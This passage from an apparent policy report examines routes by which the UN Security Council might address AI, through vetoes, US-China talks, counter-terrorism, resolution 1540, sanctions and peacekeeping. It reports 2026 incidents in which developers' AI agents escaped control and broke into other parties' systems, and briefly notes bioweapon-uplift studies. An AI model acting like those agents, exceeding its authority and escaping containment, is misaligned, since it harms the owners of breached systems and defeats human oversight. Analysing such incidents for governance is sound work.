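| COVID-19, 2020 | United States, over naming WHO | WHO's handling of the pandemic | No |
| Cyber, 2021 | No single state; Russia favoured the General Assembly | The Assembly was already working on it | Others say so; Russia denies it |
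| Nuclear weapons in space, 2024 | Russia | The draft was too narrow | The United States says so; Russia denies it |

The space case shows that a state may veto even a mild text when it feels accused. The climate and COVID-19 cases show that a text can also fail when the objecting state has nothing to hide. On AI, American opposition could end with a change of president, as it did on climate, but Russia could still argue that the subject belongs in another forum.

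### What the five want on AI

The United States turned against global AI rules well before September 2026. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored, and that December secretary of state Antony Blinken chaired the Council's AI meeting. Trump took office a month later. By September 2025 the American delegate was rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Stimson Center's account of that month's debate. Trump and his adviser Michael Kratsios took the same position at the UN a year later.

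Trump has left room for some regulation. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But Frudd reports that he also said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He seems most concerned about who would write the rules and what they would cost American companies.

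China presents itself as the supporter of shared rules. It told the Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and it has regulated algorithms and training data at home, according to The Indian Express. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for common governance rules and technical standards in July 2026. In September China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI.

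But China has not asked the Council to write those rules. It has worked through the General Assembly, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI organisation based in Shanghai. China also risks little by calling for cooperation while the United States is certain to refuse. We would learn more about its position from its vote on a draft resolution that let outsiders inspect DeepSeek.

Russia has doubted the Council's role from the start. At the Council's first AI meeting, in July 2023, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said the subject needed expert discussion that could take several years and was already under way elsewhere. In 2025 Russia still argued that Council work would duplicate the General Assembly's cyber talks and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, according to the Stimson Center.

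France and the United Kingdom have done most to bring AI to the Council. Neither would be most affected by regulation of frontier developers, which makes their position easier. Even so, France said in 2025 that the Council should work alongside other processes, including the series of AI summits, one of which it had just hosted. At that summit, the United Kingdom joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration, which China signed. Neither France nor the United Kingdom has cast a veto since 1989, so they are unlikely to block an AI text alone, though they might not always support one.

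### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, have meanwhile begun to deal with each other directly. On 25 September 2026, two days after the Council's meeting on loss of control, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

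The news site Arab48 pointed out that the White House did not say who would run the channel or which incidents would trigger it. Before the summit, Bessent had said the two sides were discussing agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

Analysts have suggested different triggers for the planned US–China AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely one is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's description if the victim were Chinese, but probably none of the known 2026 incidents would meet Chan's. The Medicare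 case would not be covered under either description, because Australia is not part of the arrangement.

Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic systems that require AI companies to report serious incidents. Such systems matter because the company usually knows of an incident before its government does. When the United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon, their own armed forces held the weapons, so each government could expect to hear of an accident quickly.

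Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Shenzhen summit nine days later produced two further claims, both from the American side:

- Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports.
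- Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

There is little evidence for either claim yet. VOA found no mention of the military understanding in written statements from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not describe any agreed mechanism. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

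Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November 2026 and that the two countries were preparing for it through their trade talks. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first round in September. Tying the dialogue to trade talks gives it senior attention but also exposes it to disputes over tariffs and chips.

The channel could still help the Council. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union settled most of the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before the General Assembly endorsed it. The Council then adopted resolution 255, which welcomed the promises of nuclear powers to help any treaty member threatened with nuclear attack. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, doubts that talks on AI will get that far soon. He told a panel that September's limited results might be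 close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA.

### When one permanent member had the bomb

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Once it was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

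Baruch also proposed punishing states that broke the rules, and said that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: a treaty that would first ban the bombs and destroy existing ones within three months. He also refused any change to the veto.

The Soviet position was self-interested but not irrational. Under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its bomb programme while the Americans still had their weapons. Without a veto, it also could not have stopped the Council, where most members sided with the United States, from punishing it. The commission approved the plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Council in June 1948 and tested a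 bomb of its own 14 months later.

Dean Acheson, who had led the committee whose report Baruch built on, thought the punishment clause was a mistake because no voting rule could make a great power submit to punishment. He believed the only practical safeguard was clear warning that a violation was happening. His reasoning is a good argument for starting with AI incident reporting and leaving penalties until later.

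In 1946 Baruch offered to surrender the American lead in atomic weapons. Discouragingly, Bessent describes keeping the American lead in AI as the best defence against Chinese models.

### Rules for everyone else

The permanent members found it much easier to agree on rules for other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that had tested a weapon before 1967, which are the five permanent members. The treaty's other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate on disarmament.

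The Council has treated nuclear testing by its permanent members differently from testing by other states. When France and China carried out tests in 1995 and 1996, the Council adopted nothing, although the General Assembly strongly deplored the testing. When India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, the Council unanimously condemned the tests within weeks. Resolution 1540 later addressed non-state actors, which were even easier to act against.

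In 2015 the permanent members accepted something like Baruch's rule on the veto in the case of Iran. Under resolution 2231, which endorsed that year's nuclear deal, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote, but none could use its veto to block their return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections.

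The five might agree on a similar bargain against the misuse of AI by others, since they have a common enemy in terrorists and other non-state actors. At the Council's November debate India, which had opposed the climate draft, called the possible misuse of AI by such groups "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). No permanent member has an interest in defending the use of AI to make biological weapons, which Dario Amodei asked governments to ban.

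A terrorist who misuses AI will probably use a model from one of the permanent members. The nuclear powers could keep their own bombs out of other people's hands, but AI companies make their money by giving other people access. According to Frudd, Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models. That isn't true of all such attacks, since the July attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's agents, but his claim shows how quickly the permanent members can go from discussing third parties to discussing each other's exports.

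The likely outcomes below are guesses from the members' stated positions and from who would pay.

| Possible binding measure | Who would bear most of the cost | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Make states punish the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction | Terrorists and their suppliers | Could pass |
| Make developers pass safety tests before publishing a powerful model's weights | Chinese developers, and Mistral | China would probably veto it |
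| Make companies check who uses their strongest hosted models | Mostly American companies | The United States would probably veto it |
| Let outsiders inspect frontier training | American and Chinese developers | Either would veto it |

Only the first measure resembles the nuclear bargain, and it would do little about loss of control, because the agents that escaped in 2026 belonged to the leading developers. An AI bargain would also have to offer something to the other 188 UN members. Guterres told the Council in November that the countries with the most AI capability bear the most responsibility, according to the Iranian newspaper Javan. Many governments would probably ask for access to the technology in return, as non-nuclear states did in the 1960s.

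### Three ways round a veto

Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, a state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on it under Chapter VI. The United Kingdom did so in 1947, when the Council recommended that it and Albania take their dispute over the Corfu Channel mines to the ICJ. Permanent members have since largely ignored the rule. Russia voted against the draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Norway's ambassador said afterwards that Russia should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter.

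Suppose Australia brought the Medicare case to the Council as a dispute with the United States, and a member drafted a recommendation on notifying such incidents. If the United States followed Article 27(3) and abstained, the draft would need nine votes from the remaining fourteen members and no veto from the other four permanent members.

The United States could reply that Australia's dispute is with OpenAI, or that the matter is only a "situation", to which the rule does not apply. The Charter does not specify who decides this. Any resulting decision would still be only a recommendation, since the duty to abstain does not extend to Chapter VII. An ally like Australia may prefer a quiet agreement with Washington. However, according to the Stimson Center, it is campaigning for a Council seat and has said it would bring its own experience of AI.

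In April 2022 the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 without a vote. It requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto. The Assembly invites the Council to send a special report on the veto, and the state that cast it may speak first or stay away. The first such debate, in June 2022, followed a Chinese and Russian veto of new sanctions on North Korea. Russia's space veto led to another in May 2024.

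The General Assembly debates that follow a veto make vetoing more embarrassing, but the Assembly cannot overturn the veto, and without one there is no debate. Estonia dropped its cyber statement before any vote, so even today's rule would not have led to a debate. As far as is publicly known, no member has put an AI resolution to a vote either. A sponsor who wanted the United States, China or Russia to defend its position before all 193 members would have to put a draft to a vote expecting it to be vetoed.

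The General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace procedure in November 1950, after the Soviet Union began vetoing resolutions on the Korean War. If a veto stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call the session, and no permanent member can veto the call.

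In the strongest example, France and the United Kingdom vetoed Council action over their own attack on Egypt in 1956. The General Assembly then called for a ceasefire and set up the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, which entered Egypt with the Egyptian government's consent. The British and French soon withdrew, but mainly because the United States put heavy financial pressure on the United Kingdom. No outside power has similar leverage over the United States or China today.

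In an AI emergency, the General Assembly could ask states to share logs, recommend that they stop buying from a particular developer, or request an advisory opinion from the ICJ, but it could not compel states to act. A recommendation on peace and security needs the support of two-thirds of the states voting. That looks achievable, given how few states opposed the AI panel's members in February 2026.

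But the Assembly created that panel in an ordinary session, and can usually discuss AI whenever it likes. The emergency procedure would mainly let it act faster and make recommendations on a crisis the Council was already handling, which Article 12 of the Charter otherwise tells it not to do.

A large majority of states can also write a treaty without the powers that matter most. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and none has joined since.

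## Could AI enter through terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or sanctions?

The United States, China and Russia disagree about AI as a separate subject, but they have voted together against terrorists for 25 years. Members that want the Council to act on AI could attach it to that work, or to the Council's work on weapons of mass destruction and sanctions. All three areas already have binding orders and committees, so the Council would not need a new agenda item. But it would deal only with AI dangers that involve terrorists, illicit weapons, or people and states under sanctions.

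### How counter-terrorism absorbed new technology

In resolution 1373, its 2001 order on terrorist financing, the Council also called on states to share information about terrorists' use of communications technology. After bombings on London's public transport killed 52 people in July 2005, the Council responded with resolution 1624 on incitement to terrorism. According to Just Security's *Global Governance of Emerging Technologies*, the major powers could not agree to require states to criminalize incitement, so they settled for asking states to "prohibit by law" such incitement and did not use Chapter VII.

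The Council and its Counter-Terrorism Committee, on which all fifteen members sit, have since added one technology after another.

| Date | Text | What it added on technology | Binding on this point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Resolution 2178 | Cooperation to stop terrorists exploiting technology to incite support; screening of travel data | No |
| February 2017 | Resolution 2341 | Cybersecurity as part of protecting critical infrastructure | No |
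| December 2017 | Resolution 2396 | Systems to collect biometric data; cooperation with technology companies on digital evidence | Yes on biometric data, no on companies |
| December 2021 | Resolution 2617 | "Other emerging technologies" alongside the internet | No |
| October 2022 | Delhi Declaration | A plan for guidance on drones, payment technology and the internet | No |
| December 2023 | Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles | Drones | No |
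| January 2025 | Algeria Guiding Principles | Virtual assets, online payments and digital fundraising | No |

By March 2026, resolution 2341 was still the only Council resolution to use the word "cybersecurity", according to Security Council Report. The permanent members accepted the word in 2017, four years before Estonia gave up on its general statement about cyber threats. They probably found it easier to agree because the resolution was about terrorist attacks on infrastructure such as power grids and airports, so no government had to worry that the resolution was aimed at it.

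Resolution 2396 followed a series of attacks by Islamic State members returning from Syria and Iraq, and by people the group had inspired. In it the Council ordered every state to develop systems for collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images, to identify terrorists. Just Security points out that there were no universal, binding rules on the use of such data then, and there are none now. A year after the resolution, the Counter-Terrorism Committee added advice on privacy and independent oversight. If the Council repeated this pattern with AI, it might order governments to use AI to find terrorists well before anyone had agreed how to control it.

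After 2017 the committee mostly turned to guidance that states are free to ignore. Just Security's article defends this approach because treaties take too long and broad principles can adapt as a technology changes. It concedes that critics have a point. A UN special rapporteur complained that officials often write such guidance "in processes that are non-transparent", and governments on and off the Council have shared that concern.

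### Has anyone agreed principles on AI?

The Counter-Terrorism Committee has no guiding principles devoted to AI, as far as is publicly known. The closest would be the guidance on the internet and other information technology that it promised in the Delhi Declaration, alongside guidance on drones and finance. By March 2026, more than three years after the declaration, it had not adopted the guidance on information technology.

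Security Council Report suggests that the subject is politically sensitive and that the committee had less existing work to draw on. For drones it could use work by the UN's civil aviation agency, and for finance the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. AI has no comparable standard-setter that governments broadly accept, so principles on AI would probably face the same delay.

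In its 2026 review of the UN's counter-terrorism strategy, the General Assembly called on states to consider measures against terrorists' use of new technologies, including AI, 3D printing, virtual assets and drones, UN Press reported. The United States and Israel rejected the text as "outdated" and "bloated". The Security Council's statement on terrorism, due in September 2026, may also mention AI, though members disagreed over which terrorist groups to name, according to Global Issues.

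Terrorists use AI, so far mainly for publicity. The UN team that monitors sanctions on the Islamic State and al-Qaida reported that al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, had used AI to translate messages into several languages. According to Security Council Report, the Islamic State had tried using AI-generated documents to get past identity checks and had circulated advice on using chatbots without attracting attention. UN Press reported that speakers at a February 2026 Council meeting on the Islamic State warned about the group's use of "advanced artificial intelligence", drones and cryptocurrency.

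Alexander Zuev, the UN's acting counter-terrorism chief, told TASS in November 2026 that worries about terrorists using AI were "well-founded" (*Acting UN under-secretary-general warns of risk of terrorists using AI*). His office had warned about the malicious use of AI in 2021, when few governments were paying attention. Zuev pointed to the General Assembly's AI dialogue and scientific panel as places for the wider work, even though terrorism is the part of the subject the Council has the most experience with.

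### What the Counter-Terrorism Committee can do

The committee's expert staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), do most of its practical work. They have three main tools.

1. **Assessing countries.** CTED's experts examine how a government is carrying out the Council's counter-terrorism resolutions. They may visit with the government's consent, and they recommend improvements and help arrange training or equipment.

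2. **Issuing guidance.** CTED drafts principles for the committee to adopt, collects good practice and publishes studies of new trends. In November 2025 it reported with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that AI can help operators maintain critical infrastructure but may also give attackers new ways to damage it.

3. **Reporting.** The committee's chair briefs the Council in public each year, usually alongside the chairs of the committee on Islamic State and al-Qaida sanctions and of the 1540 Committee, which deals with weapons of mass destruction. The ambassadors of Algeria, Denmark and Panama were due to do this in November 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing from the Chairs of the Counter-Terrorism-Related Committees* (2025).

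CTED could ask about AI during its assessments without a new resolution. On country visits, its experts could ask whether prosecutors know how to obtain a suspect's chatbot records, because the Council has already encouraged states to work with technology companies on digital evidence. They could also ask whether a hospital or power company has prepared for AI-assisted attacks, because resolution 2341 covers infrastructure protection. But CTED cannot punish a government that does badly, and it has no authority over companies.

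The Council renewed CTED's mandate in December 2025, until 5 January 2029, without changing its tasks. The United States had proposed ending the mandate in March 2028, and thirteen members objected to that date, but nobody seems to have pressed for new tasks, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025). The talks therefore went smoothly and the vote was unanimous. This suggests that members keep their consensus on terrorism partly by leaving agreed texts alone. Global Observatory's *CTED’s Mandate Renewal* (2025) adds that the UN was cutting its budget at the time, so CTED may struggle to take on much more work.

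### The 1540 Committee

The Security Council set up the 1540 Committee to monitor how states carry out resolution 1540, its 2004 order to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Resolution 2663 of November 2022 extended the committee's mandate to 30 November 2032 and provided for a full review of implementation by December 2027.

The 1540 Committee's mandate gives members an opening to discuss AI, because the Council's language on new technology is broad enough to cover it. In resolution 2663 the Council expressed grave concern that non-state actors might obtain or use weapons of mass destruction by exploiting "advances in science, technology, and international commerce". In 2016 it had called on states to take rapid scientific advances into account when carrying out resolution 1540.

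Several governments have linked AI or other advanced technologies to these threats. Algeria's delegate told the Council in August 2025 that technology, including AI, had intensified the threat, according to UN Press. The UAE Mission to the UN has warned that non-state actors could misuse AI to acquire or develop weapons of mass destruction. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the UK government called the resolution the only universal, legally binding instrument of its kind and said that the spread of advanced technologies had made the threat more acute.

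But an existing committee is easier to use than a new one only if its members can agree on who runs it, and this committee has been in poor shape to take up a new subject. It once went two years without agreeing on a programme of work, as the UAE noted. In mid-March 2026, when the Council was about to hear the committee's annual update, it still had no appointed chair, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). In mid-November, members had still not decided who would chair the Council's subsidiary bodies, according to allAfrica's *Somalia*.

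### Does AI help people make these weapons?

The evidence is mixed, and it depends on whether researchers test what people know or what they can do in a laboratory.

The best test of practical skill so far is a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site published in February 2026. It assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

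AI made no measurable difference to the main result, the share of people who completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. None of these differences was statistically significant.

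When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have helped people a lot or hindered them slightly.

The trial is reassuring about the models of 2025 but much less so about those of late 2026, because such trials take months to run and write up, and the models they test are always somewhat old by the time the results appear. It also provides little evidence about people who already have scientific training. Because so few people in either group completed all the work, the trial could have missed a modest effect on completion.

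People with AI have done better on written tests. In Anthropic's 2025 test of Claude Opus 4, participants who used the model to write plans for obtaining a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. But making a weapon takes much more than a good plan. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s and still failed to make an effective anthrax weapon, although it killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo with the nerve agent sarin.

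Developers have set thresholds for this danger, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anthropic introduced such safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make these weapons. OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent two months later. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold, substantial help to a government's weapons programme, but said such judgements were getting harder to make with confidence.

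These are companies' assessments of their own products, and saying that a capability cannot be ruled out is a weaker claim than saying it exists. The assessments are still some evidence, because stronger safeguards cost the companies money and annoy customers with legitimate questions about biology.

There is less evidence on chemical weapons. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals misused their own drug-design software as a test, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. The researchers made none of the molecules. Making a poison is usually harder than designing one, because a terrorist would need controlled ingredients, equipment and the skill to work safely.

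Together, these findings justify inexpensive precautions at the points where someone moves from planning to obtaining or making physical materials, although they do not show that AI has already put mass-casualty weapons within reach of amateurs.

### Could resolution 1540 already cover models, cloud access and gene synthesis?

Resolution 1540 requires states to control "related materials", which the Council defined to include substances, equipment and technology. An item qualifies if it could be used to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and is covered by a relevant treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a state's own control list. A government can bring such an item under the resolution by adding it to its national list.

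A government could put the weights of a dangerous AI model on its control list. Resolution 1540 would then require it to secure them and control their export. The United States came close in January 2025, when it introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but it withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The episode shows that a national list can cover models, but also that a government can quickly reverse its decision, and the 1540 Committee cannot require any state to list anything.

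Most users reach a leading AI model through a website and never receive a copy. Export controls were written for goods and technical data that move from one place to another, but here the model stays in place and only questions and answers move. A government could treat a dangerous answer as an export of technology, or require companies to check who their customers are, but it would be hard to argue that resolution 1540 already obliges every state to do so. The case is simpler when a company knowingly helps a customer build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, because states must already outlaw such assistance.

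Gene synthesis fits resolution 1540 best of the three. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and many voluntarily check orders for dangerous sequences. The Australia Group, an informal group of more than 40 governments that coordinate export controls, already lists genetic material from certain dangerous organisms. AI makes the checks harder. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that some screening software had missed AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins, and that updates let it catch most of them. Governments could make screening compulsory under their existing duties without deciding anything about AI companies.

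The committee could help by explaining these options to governments. In 2025, with Panama as chair, it produced its first voluntary reference guide on national export controls, and a later edition could cover model weights and gene synthesis.

Russia might object to that as stretching the committee's mandate, and could block it because the committee decides by consensus. The Russian Mission to the UN's *Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a Joint Briefing* welcomed cooperation among the three committees only "in strict accordance with the relevant UNSC resolutions". A voluntary guide is easier to defend under that condition than a new reporting requirement.

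### Sanctions, and what happened on North Korea

Some sanctions already reach digital services. Since at least 2015, the Council has said that the asset freeze on the Islamic State and al-Qaida covers resources used to provide "Internet hosting and related services" to anyone on the sanctions list. A paid account with an AI company is a similar service, so a company that knowingly sold one to a listed person would probably breach the freeze. When the Council renewed these sanctions in 2024, it added a reference to "other new and emerging technologies".

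The sanctions on Haiti are another precedent. The arms embargo does not specifically cover commercial drones, but the UN's expert panel concluded in 2025 that supplying them to gangs counts as assisting criminal groups and so could justify sanctions on the supplier, according to Security Council Report. The same reasoning would apply to someone who sold the gangs an AI tool for planning attacks.

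The Council's most detailed evidence on digital sanctions evasion concerns North Korea. For years a UN panel of experts documented how the country's hackers robbed banks and cryptocurrency companies, used the money to help pay for banned weapons, and spied on the officials who enforce sanctions. In its final report, in March 2024, the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion.

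Members failed twice to build on this work. In May 2022 the United States proposed a resolution to sanction the Lazarus Group, a hacking unit that the draft tied to North Korean intelligence. The draft also called on states to stop North Koreans from using their territory for cyberattacks that evade sanctions, which would have made the General Assembly's voluntary norm on the use of territory part of a sanctions resolution. The language on hacking had strong support in the talks, and thirteen members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it.

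On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that reported violations of the North Korea sanctions to the Council. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia argued that the panel had lost its objectivity and that the Council should put a time limit on the sanctions. Russia was also using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, and the panel had been investigating those transfers. The panel's mandate ended a month later, but the sanctions stayed in force.

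Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October. A year later, the team reported that North Korea had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. That is about $1.6 billion a year, nearly four times the yearly average in the panel's last count. The comparison is rough because the two bodies counted differently and more than half of the newer total came from one theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

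Little of this increase can be attributed to AI. The clearest evidence of AI-assisted sanctions evasion concerns a different source of income, the thousands of North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under false identities. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that some of them had used Claude to invent convincing backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work, though they apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. North Korea previously had to train each worker for years, which made this kind of evasion harder.

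A UN panel could have checked such a claim and put it before all fifteen members. The new team can still investigate, but all eleven of its governments oppose North Korea, so Russia and China can easily dismiss its findings. The NYU Center on International Cooperation recommends that the Council make more use of expert bodies to monitor technology-related violations. But a permanent member can veto the renewal of such bodies, as Russia did with the North Korea panel and the team that investigated chemical attacks in Syria.

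### What these routes leave out

The table applies the three routes to different kinds of AI harm.

| What happens | Counter-terrorism | Resolution 1540 | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group recruits with AI | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the group is on a list |
| An amateur uses AI to develop a biological weapon | Covered only if the aim is terrorism | Covered | Not covered |
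| North Korea steals money with the help of AI | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered, with no UN panel to investigate |
| A government uses AI to attack another country | Not covered | Not covered | Only if the Council creates a new regime |
| A faulty AI system shuts down a hospital | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A lawful developer loses control of its agents | Not covered | Not covered in practice | Not covered |

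The last row includes every incident in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other people's systems in 2026. Nobody involved was a terrorist, under sanctions or trying to build a weapon. The agents' developers were lawful companies, which largely fall outside resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor. So these routes don't cover the events that brought loss of control before the Council in September.

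State use is the other large gap. A United Nations report describes military and security uses of AI as "broad and far-reaching", from decision support in military operations to border security, and the armed forces of all five permanent members want AI for such purposes. Counter-terrorism texts can make this problem worse, since they give governments a respectable reason to buy AI surveillance tools that they may later use against journalists or political opponents.

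Some measures against terrorists would also help with accidents. A hospital that has prepared for a terrorist cyberattack is harder for a runaway agent to break into. A gene synthesis company that checks every order can stop a dangerous one whether a terrorist, a careless student or an AI agent placed it. A developer that protects its model from thieves makes it a bit harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. These measures wouldn't require the developer to test its agents properly, contain them or tell anyone when they escape.

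In return, members get texts that can pass. The Council unanimously adopted resolutions 2178, 2341, 2396 and 2663 on terrorism and weapons proliferation. But consensus on North Korea broke down once Russia needed its weapons, and consensus on AI could break down if a text began to affect American or Chinese companies.

The record on cyber threats gives little reason to expect that a narrow text on AI would lead to a broader one. The Council put cybersecurity into a resolution on terrorism in February 2017, and nine years later it still had no text on cyber threats in general. A terrorism resolution that mentioned AI would be worth having to counter terrorism, especially in biology, where controls cost little and the possible harm is enormous, but it would do little for a government in Australia's position.

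## Could AI enter through peacekeeping and the protection of civilians?

A government in Australia's position has to bring its own complaint to the Council, but a country that hosts UN peacekeepers has a mission that reports to UN headquarters whether or not the government complains. Each mission works from a mandate, the list of tasks that the Council sets in a resolution and usually renews every year. At each renewal, members can add a paragraph on a new subject without first agreeing that the subject is a threat to the peace.

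The protection of civilians has been a separate theme on the Council's agenda since 1999, and it is also a task in the mandates of the largest missions. The Council added a paragraph on climate change to several mandates. Mandates have also come to address false information, which is a much closer parallel to AI.

### How false information became a task in Congo

In July 2022, crowds attacked bases of MONUSCO, the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, after growing hostility towards it. Civilians and peacekeepers died, and the mission kept about 400 vehicles off the roads for safety, according to Security Council Report. False stories were probably only part of the cause, because armed groups were still killing people in eastern Congo more than 20 years after the first peacekeepers arrived. Security Council Report says only that the hostility coincided with the protests.

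On 12 July, about two weeks before the riots, the Council had already agreed a general presidential statement on strategic communications, proposed by Brazil. Strategic communications are a mission's efforts to explain itself to local people and answer false claims. On 20 December the Council renewed MONUSCO's mandate in resolution 2666 and told the mission to strengthen those communications and counter disinformation.

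Once a task is in its mandate, a mission can plan and budget for it. UN missions monitor social media with commercial software and a UN-built platform that looks for harmful stories and signs of fake accounts. UN headquarters has advised every mission to consider hiring an analyst to study public sources. MONUSCO could also answer rumours on Radio Okapi, which the UN has supported in Congo since 2002.

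The Secretary-General reports to the Council every three months on MONUSCO, including this work. In December 2023 the Council renewed the mandate again in resolution 2717 and linked the task to the mission's gradual withdrawal, because rumours can put civilians and UN staff in more danger while troops are leaving. MONUSCO left South Kivu in June 2024. The Council has to decide on the mission again in December 2026, according to allAfrica's *How Liberia Plans to Steer the Choice of the Next UN Secretary-General*.

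It is hard to say whether the task has worked. In 2024 surveys, nearly every peacekeeping mission reported that false information was becoming more common around it, and 44% of staff in the four largest missions said they had seen it grow. Some of the reported increase may be because missions now look for false information.

The Council's wording on false information would already cover most AI fakes, because a fabricated recording is falsified information whatever software made it. In May 2025 the Council called on the parties in South Sudan to "refrain from spreading false and falsified information undermining UNMISS, including through social media" (UNMISS is the UN mission there). That November it wanted the mission in Abyei, an area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, to "promote information integrity and counter dissemination of false and falsified information". A sponsor who wanted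 to mention AI could add "and artificial intelligence" after "social media" in the South Sudan text.

A year earlier, the South Sudan resolution had used the words "misinformation and disinformation". The wording changed after Donald Trump returned to office, most likely because his officials associate the older terms with censorship. Members were able to keep the task because they were willing to rename it.

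### Which harms involve AI?

The Secretary-General and Council members describe many wartime harms that new technology makes worse. AI's role in the best-known cases ranges from well documented to unproven.

| Harm | Case | AI's role | UN presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Gaza, from 2023 | The army says software assists its analysts; how much it decides is in dispute | No peacekeeping mission |
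| Attacks without an operator | Libya, 2020 | UN experts described an autonomous weapon but did not establish what people controlled | Political mission |
| Cloned voice | Sudan, 2023 | Strong evidence of voice-conversion software | Political mission, which closed that December |
| False stories before deadly attacks on peacekeepers | Congo and Lebanon, 2022 | None documented | Peacekeepers |
| Drone attacks on peacekeepers | Congo, 2024; Sudan, 2025 | None documented | Peacekeepers |
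| Theft of aid data | Red Cross, 2022 | None documented | Not a UN mission |

The table shows a problem with bringing AI before the Council through peacekeeping. Nobody has documented a role for AI in the cases where peacekeepers were present, and the cases with the best evidence of AI had no peacekeepers.

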